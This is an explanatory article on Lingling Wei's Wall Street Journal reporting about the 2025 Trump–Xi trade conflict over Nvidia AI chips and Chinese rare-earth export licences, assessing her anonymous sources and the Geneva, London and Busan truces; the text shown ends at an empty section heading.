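# Lingling Wei's reporting on chips and rare earths in the 2025 Trump–Xi trade talks

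## Lingling Wei, the Journal's sources and the 2025 trade conflict

Lingling Wei is the chief China correspondent of the Wall Street Journal. In 2025 she reported, alone and with colleagues, on the trade conflict between the United States and China. It began with tariffs (taxes on imports) but soon centered on American chips for artificial intelligence and Chinese rare earths, seventeen metals used in magnets, cars, weapons and chipmaking. Each government could withhold goods that the other needed. Wei tried to explain what Xi Jinping, China's leader, and the officials around President Donald Trump wanted from the conflict, and she relied heavily on anonymous sources.

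### From Shanghai to New York

Wei covers China's political economy, or how Communist Party politics decide what happens to banks, companies and trade. She grew up in China, studied journalism at Fudan University in Shanghai and then worked there for a subsidiary of the state-run China Daily. In a January 2026 interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), she told Elizabeth Economy, a China scholar there, that her editors had killed stories about laid-off textile workers who could not find jobs. She left for New York University in 1999. According to The Wire China's short biography, *Lingling Wei*, she joined Dow Jones Newswires after her master's degree, moved to the Journal in 2008 to cover real estate, and in 2011, as a new American citizen, got the China posting she had wanted since the 1990s.

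Her first assignment in Beijing was the global spread of the renminbi, China's currency, on the assumption that the country was about to free its capital flows. That didn't happen, and she found almost nothing to write about. She moved on to banks, then the wider economy, then relations with the United States. She told Economy she was proudest of a story, written with her Journal colleague and mentor Bob Davis, about why the head of China's largest bank would not become central bank governor. It explained that he had run the bank well commercially but had not done what the party wanted politically.

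Davis and Wei later wrote *Superpower Showdown* (2020), a book about the trade war of Trump's first term that includes inside details not in the public record. In *Lingling Wei on How the Trade War Led to Superpower Conflict* (2020), Wei told the student journalist Patrick Coe that in spring 2019 Xi's six colleagues on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, split three to three over a draft deal with Washington, leaving Xi with the deciding vote. She also told Coe that Chinese negotiators had courted Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury secretary, partly because he worried about the stock market, which was how Trump measured his own success. In October 2025, Wei and Gavin Bade, another Journal reporter, similarly wrote that Beijing saw the stock market as Trump's weak point. Chinese officials may have consistently believed this for years, or Wei may have been quick to hear it again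 because she had learned the theory during the first trade war.

In March 2020 Beijing expelled Wei along with other American journalists from the Journal, the New York Times and the Washington Post. The official reason was retaliation for American expulsions of Chinese journalists. Wei told Economy she later heard that officials had singled her out for her critical coverage of China's debts and her scoops about the trade negotiations, but she did not say who told her. She considered quitting to stay near her ageing parents, but they talked her out of it, and she moved back to New York in May 2020. She had been covering China from there for almost five years when the 2025 conflict began.

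### Chips, rare earths and licences

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once, which make up most of the work of training and running an AI model. The American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after ones. Three of its products recur in the 2025 trade conflict: the H20, a weaker chip designed for China to comply with earlier American rules; the stronger H200; and Blackwell, its most advanced generation on the market that year.

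Export controls are government rules that require a licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad, or forbid the sale. A licence requirement can work as a ban because officials can refuse the licence. When the US government told Nvidia in April 2025 that its H20 chip needed a licence, the company in effect lost the Chinese market, which had brought in 13 percent of its revenue the year before.

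China's rare-earth licence works the same way in the other direction. That same month, Beijing began requiring Chinese suppliers to get a licence before shipping seven of the metals to any foreign buyer, as Trivium China's *China’s commerce ministry shows signs of loosening rare earth export controls* (2025) explains. A government can apply pressure this way without announcing an embargo. *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how China formally stayed within a truce with the United States that spring but delayed the licences until American manufacturers began to shut down operations for lack of material. Delay is also hard to prove as a breach, since a ministry can always say it is still reviewing the application.

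The United States depends on these licences because China refines most of the world's rare earths. Trump signed supply deals with Australia and several Asian countries in October 2025, but Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) estimated that the new supplies would take years to arrive. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an article arguing for tighter controls on American chips, described China's AI development in 2026 as extremely dependent on them. Losing rare earths probably does damage sooner than losing the best chips, because a car factory stops without magnets, while a Chinese AI laboratory can keep working with slower chips and only later ends up with weaker models.

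In June 2025, Chinese negotiators in London appeared to tie the release of magnets for American military suppliers to Washington's curbs on exports of its most advanced AI chips, according to a Reuters report published in Pakistan Today as *US-China trade truce leaves military-use rare earth issue unresolved*. Earlier talks had dealt with opioid trafficking, tariff rates and China's trade surplus.

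### April to December 2025

- Early April: Trump announces his "Liberation Day" tariffs, and markets fall.
- April 4: China's commerce ministry imposes export controls on seven rare earths.
- April 9: NPR's Feng and Allyn (2025), in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, report that the White House has put its planned H20 curbs on hold.
- Later in April: Washington requires licences for the H20 after all.
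- May 12: In the Geneva truce, the United States cuts its tariff from 145% to 30% and China cuts its own from 125% to 10%, figures given in S&P Global's *China flexes rare earths power as it allows some export permits* (2025).
- Mid-May to early June: Washington restricts sales to China of jet-engine parts and chip-design software, according to Mining Weekly's *China’s grip on rare earths gives Xi leverage in US trade duel*.
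- June 10: Negotiators finish two days of talks with the London framework for carrying out the Geneva truce, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- Mid-July: Nvidia says it has approval to sell the H20 in China again, as Kurtenbach (2025), in *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*, reported.
- August: Trump offers to allow the sales in exchange for a 15% cut, an arrangement that Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*, called unprecedented.
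- September: Washington issues the Affiliates Rule, which extends export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms.
- October 9: China announces much wider controls on rare earths and related technology, the start of the rupture described in Caixin's *Trade War Monitor, Oct. 13* (2025).
- October 10: Trump threatens an additional 100% tariff and new export controls on software.
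- October 26: Negotiators in Kuala Lumpur agree on a framework for the two leaders to approve.
- October 30: Trump and Xi meet in South Korea and reach the one-year Busan truce.
- By December 9: Trump allows Nvidia to sell the H200 to China, a step that Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) treated as a retreat from years of national security safeguards.

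### The articles and their bylines

Wei's name is on five of the Journal's main articles about these events. Two more articles are part of the same coverage, but their authorship is unconfirmed.

- May 30: "Trade Truce Risks Falling Apart Over Rare-Earth Exports". Byline unconfirmed.
- June 3: *China's New Trade Negotiator, He Lifeng, Is Ready to Play Hardball*, by Lingling Wei.
- June 13 (reprint in the Indian newspaper Mint): *China Puts Six-Month Limit on Its Ease of Rare-Earth Export Licenses*, by Lingling Wei, Brian Schwartz and Gavin Bade.
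- September 27: "Xi Is Chasing a Huge Concession From Trump: Opposing Taiwan Independence". Byline unconfirmed.
- October 14: "China, Betting It Can Win a Trade War, Is Playing Hardball With Trump", by Lingling Wei and Gavin Bade.
- October 28: *After Demolishing the U.S.-China Relationship, Trump Is Rebuilding It His Way*, by Lingling Wei.
- November 3: *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia’s push to export AI chips to China*, by Lingling Wei, Amrith Ramkumar and Robbie Whelan.

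The May 30 article matters most here because it was an early account of the Geneva truce breaking down over rare earths. *Trade Truce Risks Falling Apart Over Rare-Earth Exports* (Political Wire, 2025) quotes it at length and credits the Journal without naming a reporter. Wei's involvement is plausible because she covered the same subject two weeks later, but that doesn't establish that she wrote the article, so it is safer to attribute it to the Journal. The same applies to the Taiwan article, which *Xi Is Chasing a Huge Concession From Trump* (Goddard, 2025) also credits only to the newspaper.

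### Reporting on Beijing from outside

Wei told Economy that she covers a system "intentionally built to keep the outside world guessing". Her example was that month's fall of Zhang Youxia, who ranked second only to Xi in the military command. Zhang missed a study session chaired by Xi, a kind of meeting nobody skips, so Wei's team started looking into his absence. They had the story by a Friday. Wei asked her editors to wait for one more sign, Zhang's absence from the next Politburo meeting, and that night the Journal asked the Chinese defence ministry for comment. Beijing announced the investigation the following day, so the Journal lost the scoop.

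The Journal then reported on an internal briefing at which senior officers heard the allegations against Zhang, including a claim that he had leaked nuclear secrets to the United States. Wei said that she and her colleagues knew what the officers had been told but had not verified any of it, and that they wanted readers to take the article as "one data point".

Her trade stories need to be read the same way. When Wei and Bade wrote that Xi was betting the American economy could not stand a long trade war, they attributed it to "people close to Beijing's decision-making". Their reporting established that such people said this, but not that Xi thought it.

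Readers have to judge the Journal's unnamed sources mostly by the printed descriptions of them, which vary considerably. The profile of He Lifeng, the vice premier who led China's negotiators in 2025, quotes a Chinese official who took part in some of the first-term talks as saying that He's predecessor, Liu He, "was too nice", in a passage reproduced by the markets site investingLive (2025). That official was well placed to describe Liu, but less clearly placed to predict what He Lifeng would do next. Several articles cite "people who consult with Chinese officials", who could be scholars, retired officials or business executives. These people are one step away from the officials and at least two from Xi. Wei told Economy that her own contacts include people in China and the United States who have talked to Chinese officials. Wei and colleagues attributed the opening of their Blackwell article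 to "current and former administration officials", without specifying who was still in office when Trump's aides argued over the chips.

Wei also quotes people by name. The four experts in the two October articles, Evan Medeiros, Daniel Bahar, Rush Doshi and Ryan Hass, all used to work for the US government. Readers can look up their records and allow for their politics. But the four are interpreting Beijing's behaviour from outside, so when they agree with an unnamed source, they are not confirming the source's account first-hand.

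Some claims in these stories can be checked against records. In the June article, Wei and colleagues reported that China was limiting rare-earth licences for American carmakers and manufacturers to six months. Companies holding the licences can check this against the expiry dates. According to Trivium China, Reuters had already reported that suppliers to three American carmakers had received six-month licences. The June article also said, citing people who consult with Chinese officials, that Beijing wanted to keep leverage for later negotiations, a claim about motive that no document is likely to settle.

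On May 30, the day the Journal published its story about the faltering truce, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, accused China on television of "slow rolling" its compliance (Fortune, 2025). His remarks may be weaker support for the story than they seem, because part of his evidence was press coverage. He told viewers that they could "just read in the news" that China was choking off minerals. Greer was also one of the American negotiators in Geneva, and his statement shows how Washington understood the deal but not what China had agreed to.

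Two days after the Taiwan article appeared, Bloomberg's *Xi Pushes Trump to Oppose Taiwan Independence in Major Shift* (2025) gave it some support, reporting that China had asked Washington to declare that it "opposes" the island's independence. This went a little further than the Journal, which had reported that Xi planned to press for the change. Bloomberg cited one unnamed person, and nobody outside the two newsrooms can tell whether the Journal had spoken to the same person.

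The October 14 article drew the angriest denial. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it "terrible" and accused the newspaper of taking "dictation" from the Chinese Communist Party, according to Kaohoon International's *Bessent Insists US-China Trade Policy Tied to Economics*. He also insisted that falling stocks would not push the administration into negotiating. His claim about what Trump would do could not refute the article, because Wei and Bade had described what Beijing believed about Trump.

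The charge of dictation raises a fair question about motive. A commentator at investingLive (2025), who found the Journal's report broadly convincing, still called it an odd leak and took it as a message from Beijing. China would gain if Washington thought it was ready to hold out, so people close to China's leaders had a reason to talk to an American newspaper that week. What they said could still be true, because officials in Beijing may well have believed that Trump would fold and also wanted him to know they believed it.

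## How rare earths became Beijing's leverage

### The April licences and the Geneva truce

The people who told Wei and Bade in October that Xi expected Trump to fold had a precedent in mind, the truce reached that May. The events leading to that truce began on April 4, two days after Trump ordered his Liberation Day tariffs, when China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, issued a licensing rule for seven metals: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025 of The Ministry of Commerce* (2025) also covers oxides, alloys and several kinds of finished magnet. The ministry justified the rule on grounds of national security and non-proliferation and did not mention the tariffs.

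Magnets soon ran short. CSIS estimated in June that Chinese officials had approved only about 25 percent of the licence applications. Ford stopped building the Explorer in Chicago for a week in May, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift.

In Geneva, each government cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points, suspending 24 of those points for 90 days and removing the rest. China's promise on non-tariff measures was much vaguer. In the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), China agreed to suspend or remove the "non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since April 2. The text never mentions rare earths. The licensing rule fell within that period, but it was officially a non-proliferation measure aimed at no particular country, so Beijing could argue that it had promised less than Washington thought.

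The Journal's May 30 article filled that gap. According to the passage in Political Wire, American negotiators told He Lifeng that they would agree to a 90-day tariff truce if Beijing resumed rare-earth exports, and He accepted in the final hours of the talks. Greer's public complaints fit this account, but the Chinese side did not confirm it. When Fortune asked China's embassy in Washington about Trump's charge that Beijing had "totally violated" the agreement, the spokesman, Liu Pengyu, neither admitted nor denied a promise on minerals. Liu instead complained about American export controls on semiconductors (Ma, 2025, *U.S. trade rep says China still restricts rare earths*).

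Liu's answer may have been to the point, though it looks like a change of subject. According to Blockworks' *Trump takes to social media to complain about China trade talks*, the Journal traced the slow licences to a US Commerce Department warning about the use of Ascend chips, the AI chips of the Chinese technology company Huawei. The department issued the warning on May 12, the day the truce was announced. CSIS's *London Calling* also lists the Huawei guidance, which covered chip use inside China, among Beijing's grievances. If the Journal is right, a dispute over AI chips helped to break the Geneva truce within weeks.

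Some of the delay may have been administrative. A source in a Reuters article carried by Pakistan Today put the pending applications in the tens of thousands, while CSIS wrote that hundreds had been submitted. Nobody outside the ministry seems to have had a reliable count. If the larger figure was even roughly right, a new licensing system would have been slow without any order to delay.

### What Washington gave up in London

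Washington responded in late May with restrictions of its own on jet-engine parts, ethane (a gas used to make plastics) and chip-design software, imposing some of them through private letters to individual companies. Bloomberg's reporters wrote in Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* that none of these measures seemed meant to last and that officials were using them to get rare-earth licences approved.

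On June 9, as the London talks opened, the Journal reported that Trump had authorized Bessent's team to trade away the new restrictions. MishTalk's *Trump Gives Negotiators the Green Light to Lift US Export Controls* quotes the article without a byline, so it cannot be credited to Wei. The article quoted the trade lawyer Kevin Wolf, who said there was "no precedent" for using export controls as leverage in trade negotiations.

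Officials confirmed the basic exchange almost at once. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on television that same day that Washington would ease export controls immediately after a "handshake" on rare earths. *U.S. and China agree on framework to resolve trade dispute* (Lawless and Moritsugu, 2025) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying after the talks that American measures would "come down" once China approved the licences. On June 27, MOFCOM said that China would review and approve eligible applications and that the United States would in turn lift "a series of restrictive measures" (Fortune, 2025).

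In its sentence, MOFCOM doesn't name rare earths or say how long a licence would last. Wei and colleagues reported a six-month limit, which gave Beijing a second chance to apply pressure without issuing a new rule. A licence granted in late June would run out around Christmas, and the American buyer's supplier would have to apply again.

Wei and colleagues reported that Washington agreed in return to relax curbs on products such as jet engines, related parts and ethane. Some chip-related controls were also open to negotiation in London, but controls on AI chips officially were not. The Journal's June 9 article had included chip-design software among the restrictions that Bessent's team could lift. Hassett said he was talking about controls on "other semiconductors" and ruled out the "very, very high end Nvidia stuff", in which he included the H20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US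 Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls* (2025).

That position held for about five weeks. When Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July, Lutnick said the decision was part of the negotiations over rare earths and magnets, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal* (2025). The same article cites a Financial Times report that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had instructions to avoid tough moves against China. Shipments of rare earths and magnets did recover in June and July, according to S&P Global (2026), so for a while Washington got the supplies it had bargained for.

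### The September rule and the October controls

In August the two governments extended the tariff truce. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) sets out the terms. On September 29 the export-control bureau announced the Affiliates Rule.

The rule builds on the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that cannot receive many American goods without a licence. Before September, a subsidiary that was not on the list could often buy goods that its parent could not. The rule extends the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. It adds together all the listed owners' direct and indirect stakes (Federal Register, 2025), so it covers a joint venture if two listed companies each own a quarter of it.

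China responded ten days later with several announcements. The most far-reaching, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (MOFCOM, 2025), extended Chinese licensing to goods made in other countries. From December 1, a foreign company would need Beijing's permission to export certain magnets, parts containing them and chipmaking materials if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the item's value. A German firm shipping a motor component to Ohio could have needed a Chinese licence because of the dysprosium in its magnet. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, noted that observers were calling this China's version of the foreign direct product rule, the US regulation controlling foreign goods made with American technology.

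MOFCOM also borrowed from the Affiliates Rule by saying it would in principle refuse licences to subsidiaries in which a blacklisted parent held 50 percent or more. It would refuse military users too, and would review case by case any applications involving advanced logic and memory chips or AI research with potential military uses. In April the ministry had gained leverage over car factories, and the new notice would have extended that leverage to the supply chain for AI hardware.

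On October 10 Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, starting November 1. Analysts disagreed about who had escalated. Rush Doshi, a former Biden administration official, told Wei and Bade that China had decided to "massively escalate", whereas the consultancy Trivium China (2025) later described Beijing's approach that autumn as proportional retaliation against American provocation. The Affiliates Rule did come first, and it affected a very large number of Chinese companies. But China went well beyond responding in kind when it claimed the power to license exports between other countries. MOFCOM had probably prepared much of this licensing system before the rule, because ten days is a short time to draft one.

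### The bet on the stock market

Wei and Bade's article of October 14, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, explained why Beijing was willing to take the risk. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Trump treats the stock market as a running score of his presidency, and he has tended to retreat when his trade policies push it down.
2. An escalating trade war would push it down again, as in April.
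3. The American economy was in poor shape for such a fight, with hiring slowing, manufacturing contracting and prices rising.
4. Xi could hold out longer, because he is far less beholden to markets, even with a collapsed property sector and heavy debts at home.
5. Trump had already relented in May, after China used its leverage over magnets.
6. Another market fall would therefore bring him to the summit with Xi ready to offer concessions, and he would not use Washington's own considerable leverage.

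The unnamed people close to Beijing's decision-making supplied the second, fifth and sixth steps. Wei and Bade stated the first and fourth in their own voice and attributed the third to Chinese officials in general.

The fifth step doesn't quite fit with the others, because it is evidence that Trump gives way when factories run out of magnets rather than when share prices fall. Markets had crashed in April and carmakers were running short of magnets by May, so the Geneva truce doesn't show which pressure moved him. In his own account of the precedent, Doshi mentioned only magnets.

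Events around the article's publication were ambiguous too. American shares fell sharply on Friday, October 10, but Beijing softened its tone that Sunday, which Wei and Bade judged a tactical pause. On Tuesday shares dropped again after China sanctioned American units of a South Korean shipping company, then partly recovered the same day. By October 25, with negotiators meeting in Kuala Lumpur, Ma (2025) was reporting that some on Wall Street thought Beijing had overplayed its hand.

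### What changed at Busan

The two governments released no joint text of the Busan truce, but the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*, found their separate accounts generally consistent. The table draws on the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), MOFCOM's summary, and Lowenkron's *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms* (2025).

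| Measure | Start | Outcome at Busan |
|---|---|---|
| US "reciprocal" tariff, 24 points | April 2025, on hold since May | On hold until November 10, 2026 |
| US tariff over fentanyl | Early 2025 | Cut from 20% to 10% |
| Affiliates Rule | September 29 | On hold for one year |
| US threat of a further 100% tariff | October 10 | Dropped |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 4 | Still in force; the two accounts differ on easing |
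| Chinese controls on foreign-made goods | October 9 | On hold for one year |
| Chinese retaliatory tariffs, including on farm goods | From March 4 | On hold, according to the White House |
| US port and shipping measures, and China's response | 2025 | On hold for one year |

According to the White House, China also agreed to restrict chemicals used to make fentanyl, to end its investigations of American chip companies, and to buy at least 12 million metric tons of American soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years.

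The White House and MOFCOM accounts differ on the April licences. The White House announced that China would issue "general licenses", which would let approved exports proceed without a new application for each shipment, and called this "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". MOFCOM promised only to suspend the October 9 measures and did not mention general licences or the April rule in its summary. When the ministry formalized the pause in early November, the law firm Pillsbury noted that some restrictions on rare earths and other critical minerals remained in place.

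Events after the summit were closer to the Chinese account. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *China and US Still to Agree on Rare Earth Deal* (2025) reported that negotiators were still working out the terms of the general licences. Also in November, Mining.com's *China moves to shield rare earths from US military use* relayed a report by Jon Emont and colleagues at the Journal that Beijing was designing a system to speed up approvals for civilian buyers while shutting out companies with ties to the American military. By Christmas, according to Bloomberg's *US Rare Earth Firms Still See China Curbs Despite Trump Deal* (2025), China was delivering more finished magnets but still holding back the materials that American firms needed to make their own. Holding back those materials makes sense if China wants to keep its customers dependent.

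Beijing may not have needed the October controls. Chinese magnet exports to the United States fell 29% in September from the month before, according to an extract from Emont's article in Law in Action's *Who is Afraid of China?*. The October notice did not yet exist, and the Affiliates Rule appeared only at the very end of September. One month's trade figures can move for many reasons, but exports could evidently fall steeply under the April licensing system.

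It is more accurate to say that both sides retreated in October than that Trump folded. Trump dropped the 100% tariff and suspended a month-old security rule, while China suspended its even newer October 9 controls. Together, these three moves returned both sides to their late-September positions. Beyond that, China gained a ten-point tariff cut, and the United States gained soybean sales, promises on fentanyl and a disputed promise on licences. Trump also left Busan without approving Nvidia's request to sell a reduced Blackwell chip in China. Ryan Hass, a former security official whom Wei and Bade quoted by name, had predicted no major breakthroughs and perhaps an extension of the truce. His prediction was closer to the outcome than those of the unnamed people they cited.

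Over the whole year, the balance looks better for Beijing. At the start of 2025, American carmakers needed no Chinese licence for these magnets and Washington did not bargain over export controls. By November both had changed. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Trump and Xi Turn Back the Clock*, saw the summit as a display of China's growing strengths. OSW (2025), a Warsaw research institute, thought that the pause suited both governments but that Beijing regarded it as a success. A contributor to the Asia Society's *Trump and Xi Meet in Busan* wrote that American tariff threats would be less credible from then on.

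Trump may have dropped the 100% tariff because he feared a fall in share prices, because he feared another magnet shortage, or because he had always meant to trade it away. The magnet explanation has the best public support, since Bessent himself said Washington got rare earths in return for suspending the Affiliates Rule.

### The senators' objection

Eight Democratic senators, led by Ron Wyden, objected to that trade in a November 12 letter to Trump (Office of Senator Wyden, 2025). They wrote that earlier presidents had refused to negotiate away national security controls, while Trump had made them "a chip to bargain away". Huawei's use of subsidiaries, they noted, had forced the government to blacklist at least 149 of them one by one. They also cited an estimate that the rule would have covered 20,000 more affiliates of listed companies in China alone. They warned that a year's pause would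 give those companies time to rearrange their ownership before the rule returned.

Bessent defended the bargain as an exchange of equal kind, telling Fox Business that Washington was suspending the rule "in return for the suspension on [China's] rare-earth licensing regime", according to Kharon, a firm that sells sanctions research. The senators answered that Trump had received "very little". That understates the concession, because the suspended October 9 notice would have given Beijing a veto over a good deal of manufacturing outside China. But China kept its April licensing regime, the one that had actually stopped factories, so Bessent's description was too generous.

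The harm from the pause is hard to measure. The export-control bureau expected it to spare exporters only 245 licence applications in the year, very few compared with the 20,000 affiliates. Many of those affiliates may never have ordered controlled goods, and some sellers would have abandoned a sale before applying. The senators warned that subsidiaries could obtain technology such as AI chips, but advanced chips already needed a licence for China regardless of the buyer, so the rule probably mattered more for other technology and for smuggling through third countries. The senators' point about restructuring is stronger, because Washington can restore a tariff in full after a year, but the rule would not automatically cover a subsidiary whose parent had cut its stake to 49 percent in the meantime.

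The senators were also late, in a sense, because Washington had already traded export controls in London. Those restrictions were only weeks old and looked designed for bargaining, whereas the Affiliates Rule closed a loophole that the administration's own officials had called a threat to national security. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, had warned in June that the London talks would let China insist on putting export controls on future agendas. Under the terms of the suspension, the rule returns on November 10, 2026 unless the bureau grants an extension. MOFCOM welcomed the pause within days as an important step and said the two countries would keep discussing the matter, according to China Daily's *China says US pause on 50% ownership rule vital step* (2025).

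## How Nvidia's chip sales to China were allowed and blocked

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, repeatedly took his company's case directly to Trump in 2025. Wei and her colleagues reconstructed two of the decisions that followed. Washington stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April and allowed them again that summer. In October Trump dropped Huang's request to sell a Blackwell chip in China, though he approved the H200 a few weeks later. But Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips that Washington approved.

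### What the H20 can do

AI companies need chips to train models and to run them. Training adjusts a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, over weeks of calculation on thousands of linked chips, so it depends mostly on how fast the chips calculate. Running the finished model to answer users' requests depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, because it has to read the weights again for every word or part of a word in the answer.

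The American rules in force when Nvidia designed the H20 limited calculating speed but not memory speed, so Nvidia reduced the chip's calculating speed and kept its memory fast. Washington had already barred the H100, a chip of the same Hopper generation, from China. The H20 calculates at roughly a seventh of the H100's speed, but its memory is slightly faster. Chinese companies can run finished models on the H20 well. Training a large model on it is possible but wasteful, because the job needs about seven times as many H20s as H100s, and linking more chips causes delays.

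The H20 is a weak chip for training AI models but not for running them, and the two jobs have started to overlap. Developers now train models partly by having them produce huge numbers of practice answers and rewarding the good ones, and the H20 is well suited to producing those answers.

### The April ban and the July reversal

Wei, Raffaele Huang and Amrith Ramkumar reported on Nvidia's H20 chip in an August 2025 Journal article. They described Jensen Huang's April dinner with Trump and a pledge to invest $500 billion in the United States. Elon Musk, then an adviser to Trump, argued against Jensen Huang's position. Musk had interests on both sides, since his company xAI buys Nvidia's chips and competes with Chinese AI laboratories. The White House shelved its planned curbs but imposed them later in April, so the dinner and the pledge delayed them by a few weeks at most.

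By July, Lutnick and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, both supported the sales. Huang met Trump on July 10, and within days Nvidia announced that it could sell the H20 in China again.

According to the August article, Beijing in return approved a $35 billion deal in the chip-software industry and froze an inquiry into Nvidia. Neither step proves that the two governments had agreed on a swap. American restrictions on chip-design software had been discussed in London, so Beijing may have approved the deal in return for relief from them.

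Lutnick tied the H20 decision to the talks over rare earths, and Fortune (2025) also said Chinese pressure had probably played a role. But some American officials told The Wire China (2025) that the administration had left such decisions to the president's whim rather than deliberately reversing its strategy. They said it had gutted the bodies that used to make export-control policy, including the National Security Council. A former official compared the situation to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists".

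These explanations are compatible, but lobbying alone can't account for the timing. Huang already had access to Trump in April, and the administration still blocked the sales. Between then and July, he gained supporters in the administration, and American factories ran short of magnets. Huang's access probably kept Trump considering the sales, while the shortage gave Washington a reason to allow them.

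### The 15% payment

In August Trump asked for 20% of Nvidia's H20 sales in China, and Huang bargained him down to 15%. Huang had said that $15 billion of sales was at stake. On that figure, the government would have collected $2.25 billion at 15%, compared with $3 billion at 20%. Without a licence, Nvidia could not have made those sales, which explains why it accepted terms unfamiliar to American exporters. AMD, Nvidia's smaller American rival, accepted the same rate for a comparable chip.

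The payment is hard to defend on security grounds. Giving the Treasury a share of the H20's price did not reduce any danger the chip posed in Chinese hands, and if it posed none, Nvidia should not have needed a licence. The arrangement also gave the government that polices these exports a financial interest in larger sales. Some lawyers also thought the payment worked like a tax that Congress had not authorized, according to *Trump blocked Nvidia from exporting its advanced Blackwell AI chips to China*, a rewrite of the Journal's November article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

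Soon after the terms became public, Chinese authorities privately told companies not to buy the chip, according to the same rewrite, which also reports that Nvidia had sold no H20s in China since April. If so, Washington had received nothing from its 15% share by early November.

### Beijing's response to the H20

Lutnick's remarks may have helped to spoil the sale. According to Fortune, he said on television in July that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", and dismissed the H20 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip. This probably put off a Chinese government worried about foreign dependence. Elizabeth Economy made much the same point to Wei in their Hoover Institution conversation, and Wei agreed that the Chinese reaction was part of Nvidia's trouble.

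Chinese officials also had practical reasons to hold out. Two people familiar with discussions in the Chinese market said Beijing did not want to settle for a chip so far behind Blackwell and expected domestic rivals to match the H20 soon, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025). The article also reports Huang's complaint that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% in 2022 to virtually zero. Refusing the H20 may also have been a way to bargain for a better chip. If so, it worked, since Trump offered the much stronger H200 before the end of the year.

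The freeze on the Nvidia inquiry did not last. The Edge Singapore reported that in the months before Busan, China started or stepped up investigations of several American chipmakers, including Nvidia. The White House then listed an end to such investigations among China's promises at the summit, but Greer said only that he expected them "to go away". Beijing can resume a frozen inquiry as easily as it can withdraw a six-month rare-earth licence.

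### The Blackwell request

Huang wanted to sell China a version of Blackwell with reduced performance, according to Asia Business Daily's *Trump Considered Allowing Blackwell Exports*, which summarizes the Journal's November article. In August Trump had said he might accept a version with 30% to 50% less capability. Servers with the full B200, a leading Blackwell model, train AI models about three times as fast as servers with the H100. If the cut applied evenly, even the weakest version in Trump's range would have trained models one and a half times as fast as the H100, which Washington considered too powerful to allow into China.

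Reporters called the expected chip the B30A. Nvidia told The Wire China that no product of that name was "planned, designed, or produced". The denial was narrow, because Huang had said in August that he was preparing a new product for China.

On October 29, the day before he met Xi, Trump said publicly that they would be "speaking about Blackwells". Nvidia's shares rose to a record, making it the first company worth $5 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Soars as Trump Fuels Hopes of China Blackwell Sales* (2025). After the meeting, Trump said they had talked about chips but not about approving Blackwell sales.

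Current and former officials told Wei and colleagues that Trump had wanted to raise Huang's request with Xi, but that almost all his top advisers opposed it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and others told Trump that the sales would threaten national security because they would strengthen China's AI data centers and backfire on the United States. Greer and Lutnick also objected, although they were leading the trade talks and might have welcomed another concession to offer. Washington was already preparing other concessions in return for rare-earth magnets, which may have made it easier to leave the chips out. Faced with this opposition, Trump decided not to bring up Blackwell with Xi.

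Trump's public remarks support the beginning and end of this account. The description of the argument among his advisers comes from the unnamed officials, though Greer's public comments are consistent with it. The Edge Singapore reported that Greer called the Blackwell chips "crown jewels" that "were not really on the table".

The rewrite on MEXC dates Trump's review with his advisers to two days before the summit. If that is right, he was still promising to discuss Blackwell a day after most of them had objected. He may not have decided until the last hours, or he may have wanted Xi to keep expecting an offer. Either way, he dropped a plan that had just sent Nvidia, the country's most valuable company, to a record high. That is one piece of evidence against the theory, which Wei and Bade had attributed to Beijing two weeks earlier, that share prices drive his China policy.

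Lutnick had supported selling China the H20 but opposed selling it Blackwell. These positions are compatible, because his July argument was for selling China enough to keep its developers on American technology, not for selling it the best chips. The difficulty is deciding how advanced the chips sold to China can be.

On November 4, the day after the article appeared, White House spokeswoman Karoline Leavitt said the administration was not interested in selling Blackwell to China "at this time", according to The Standard's *Nvidia cannot sell its most advanced AI chip to China*. Trump had already told CBS's "60 Minutes" that the most advanced chips were not for other countries, but did not make clear whether that included the reduced version. Clifford (2025), in *Nvidia’s Blackwell Not For Sale to China ‘At This Time’*, noted that Bessent had suggested China might get Blackwell once it was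 outdated.

### The H200 and Wei's view of the lobbying

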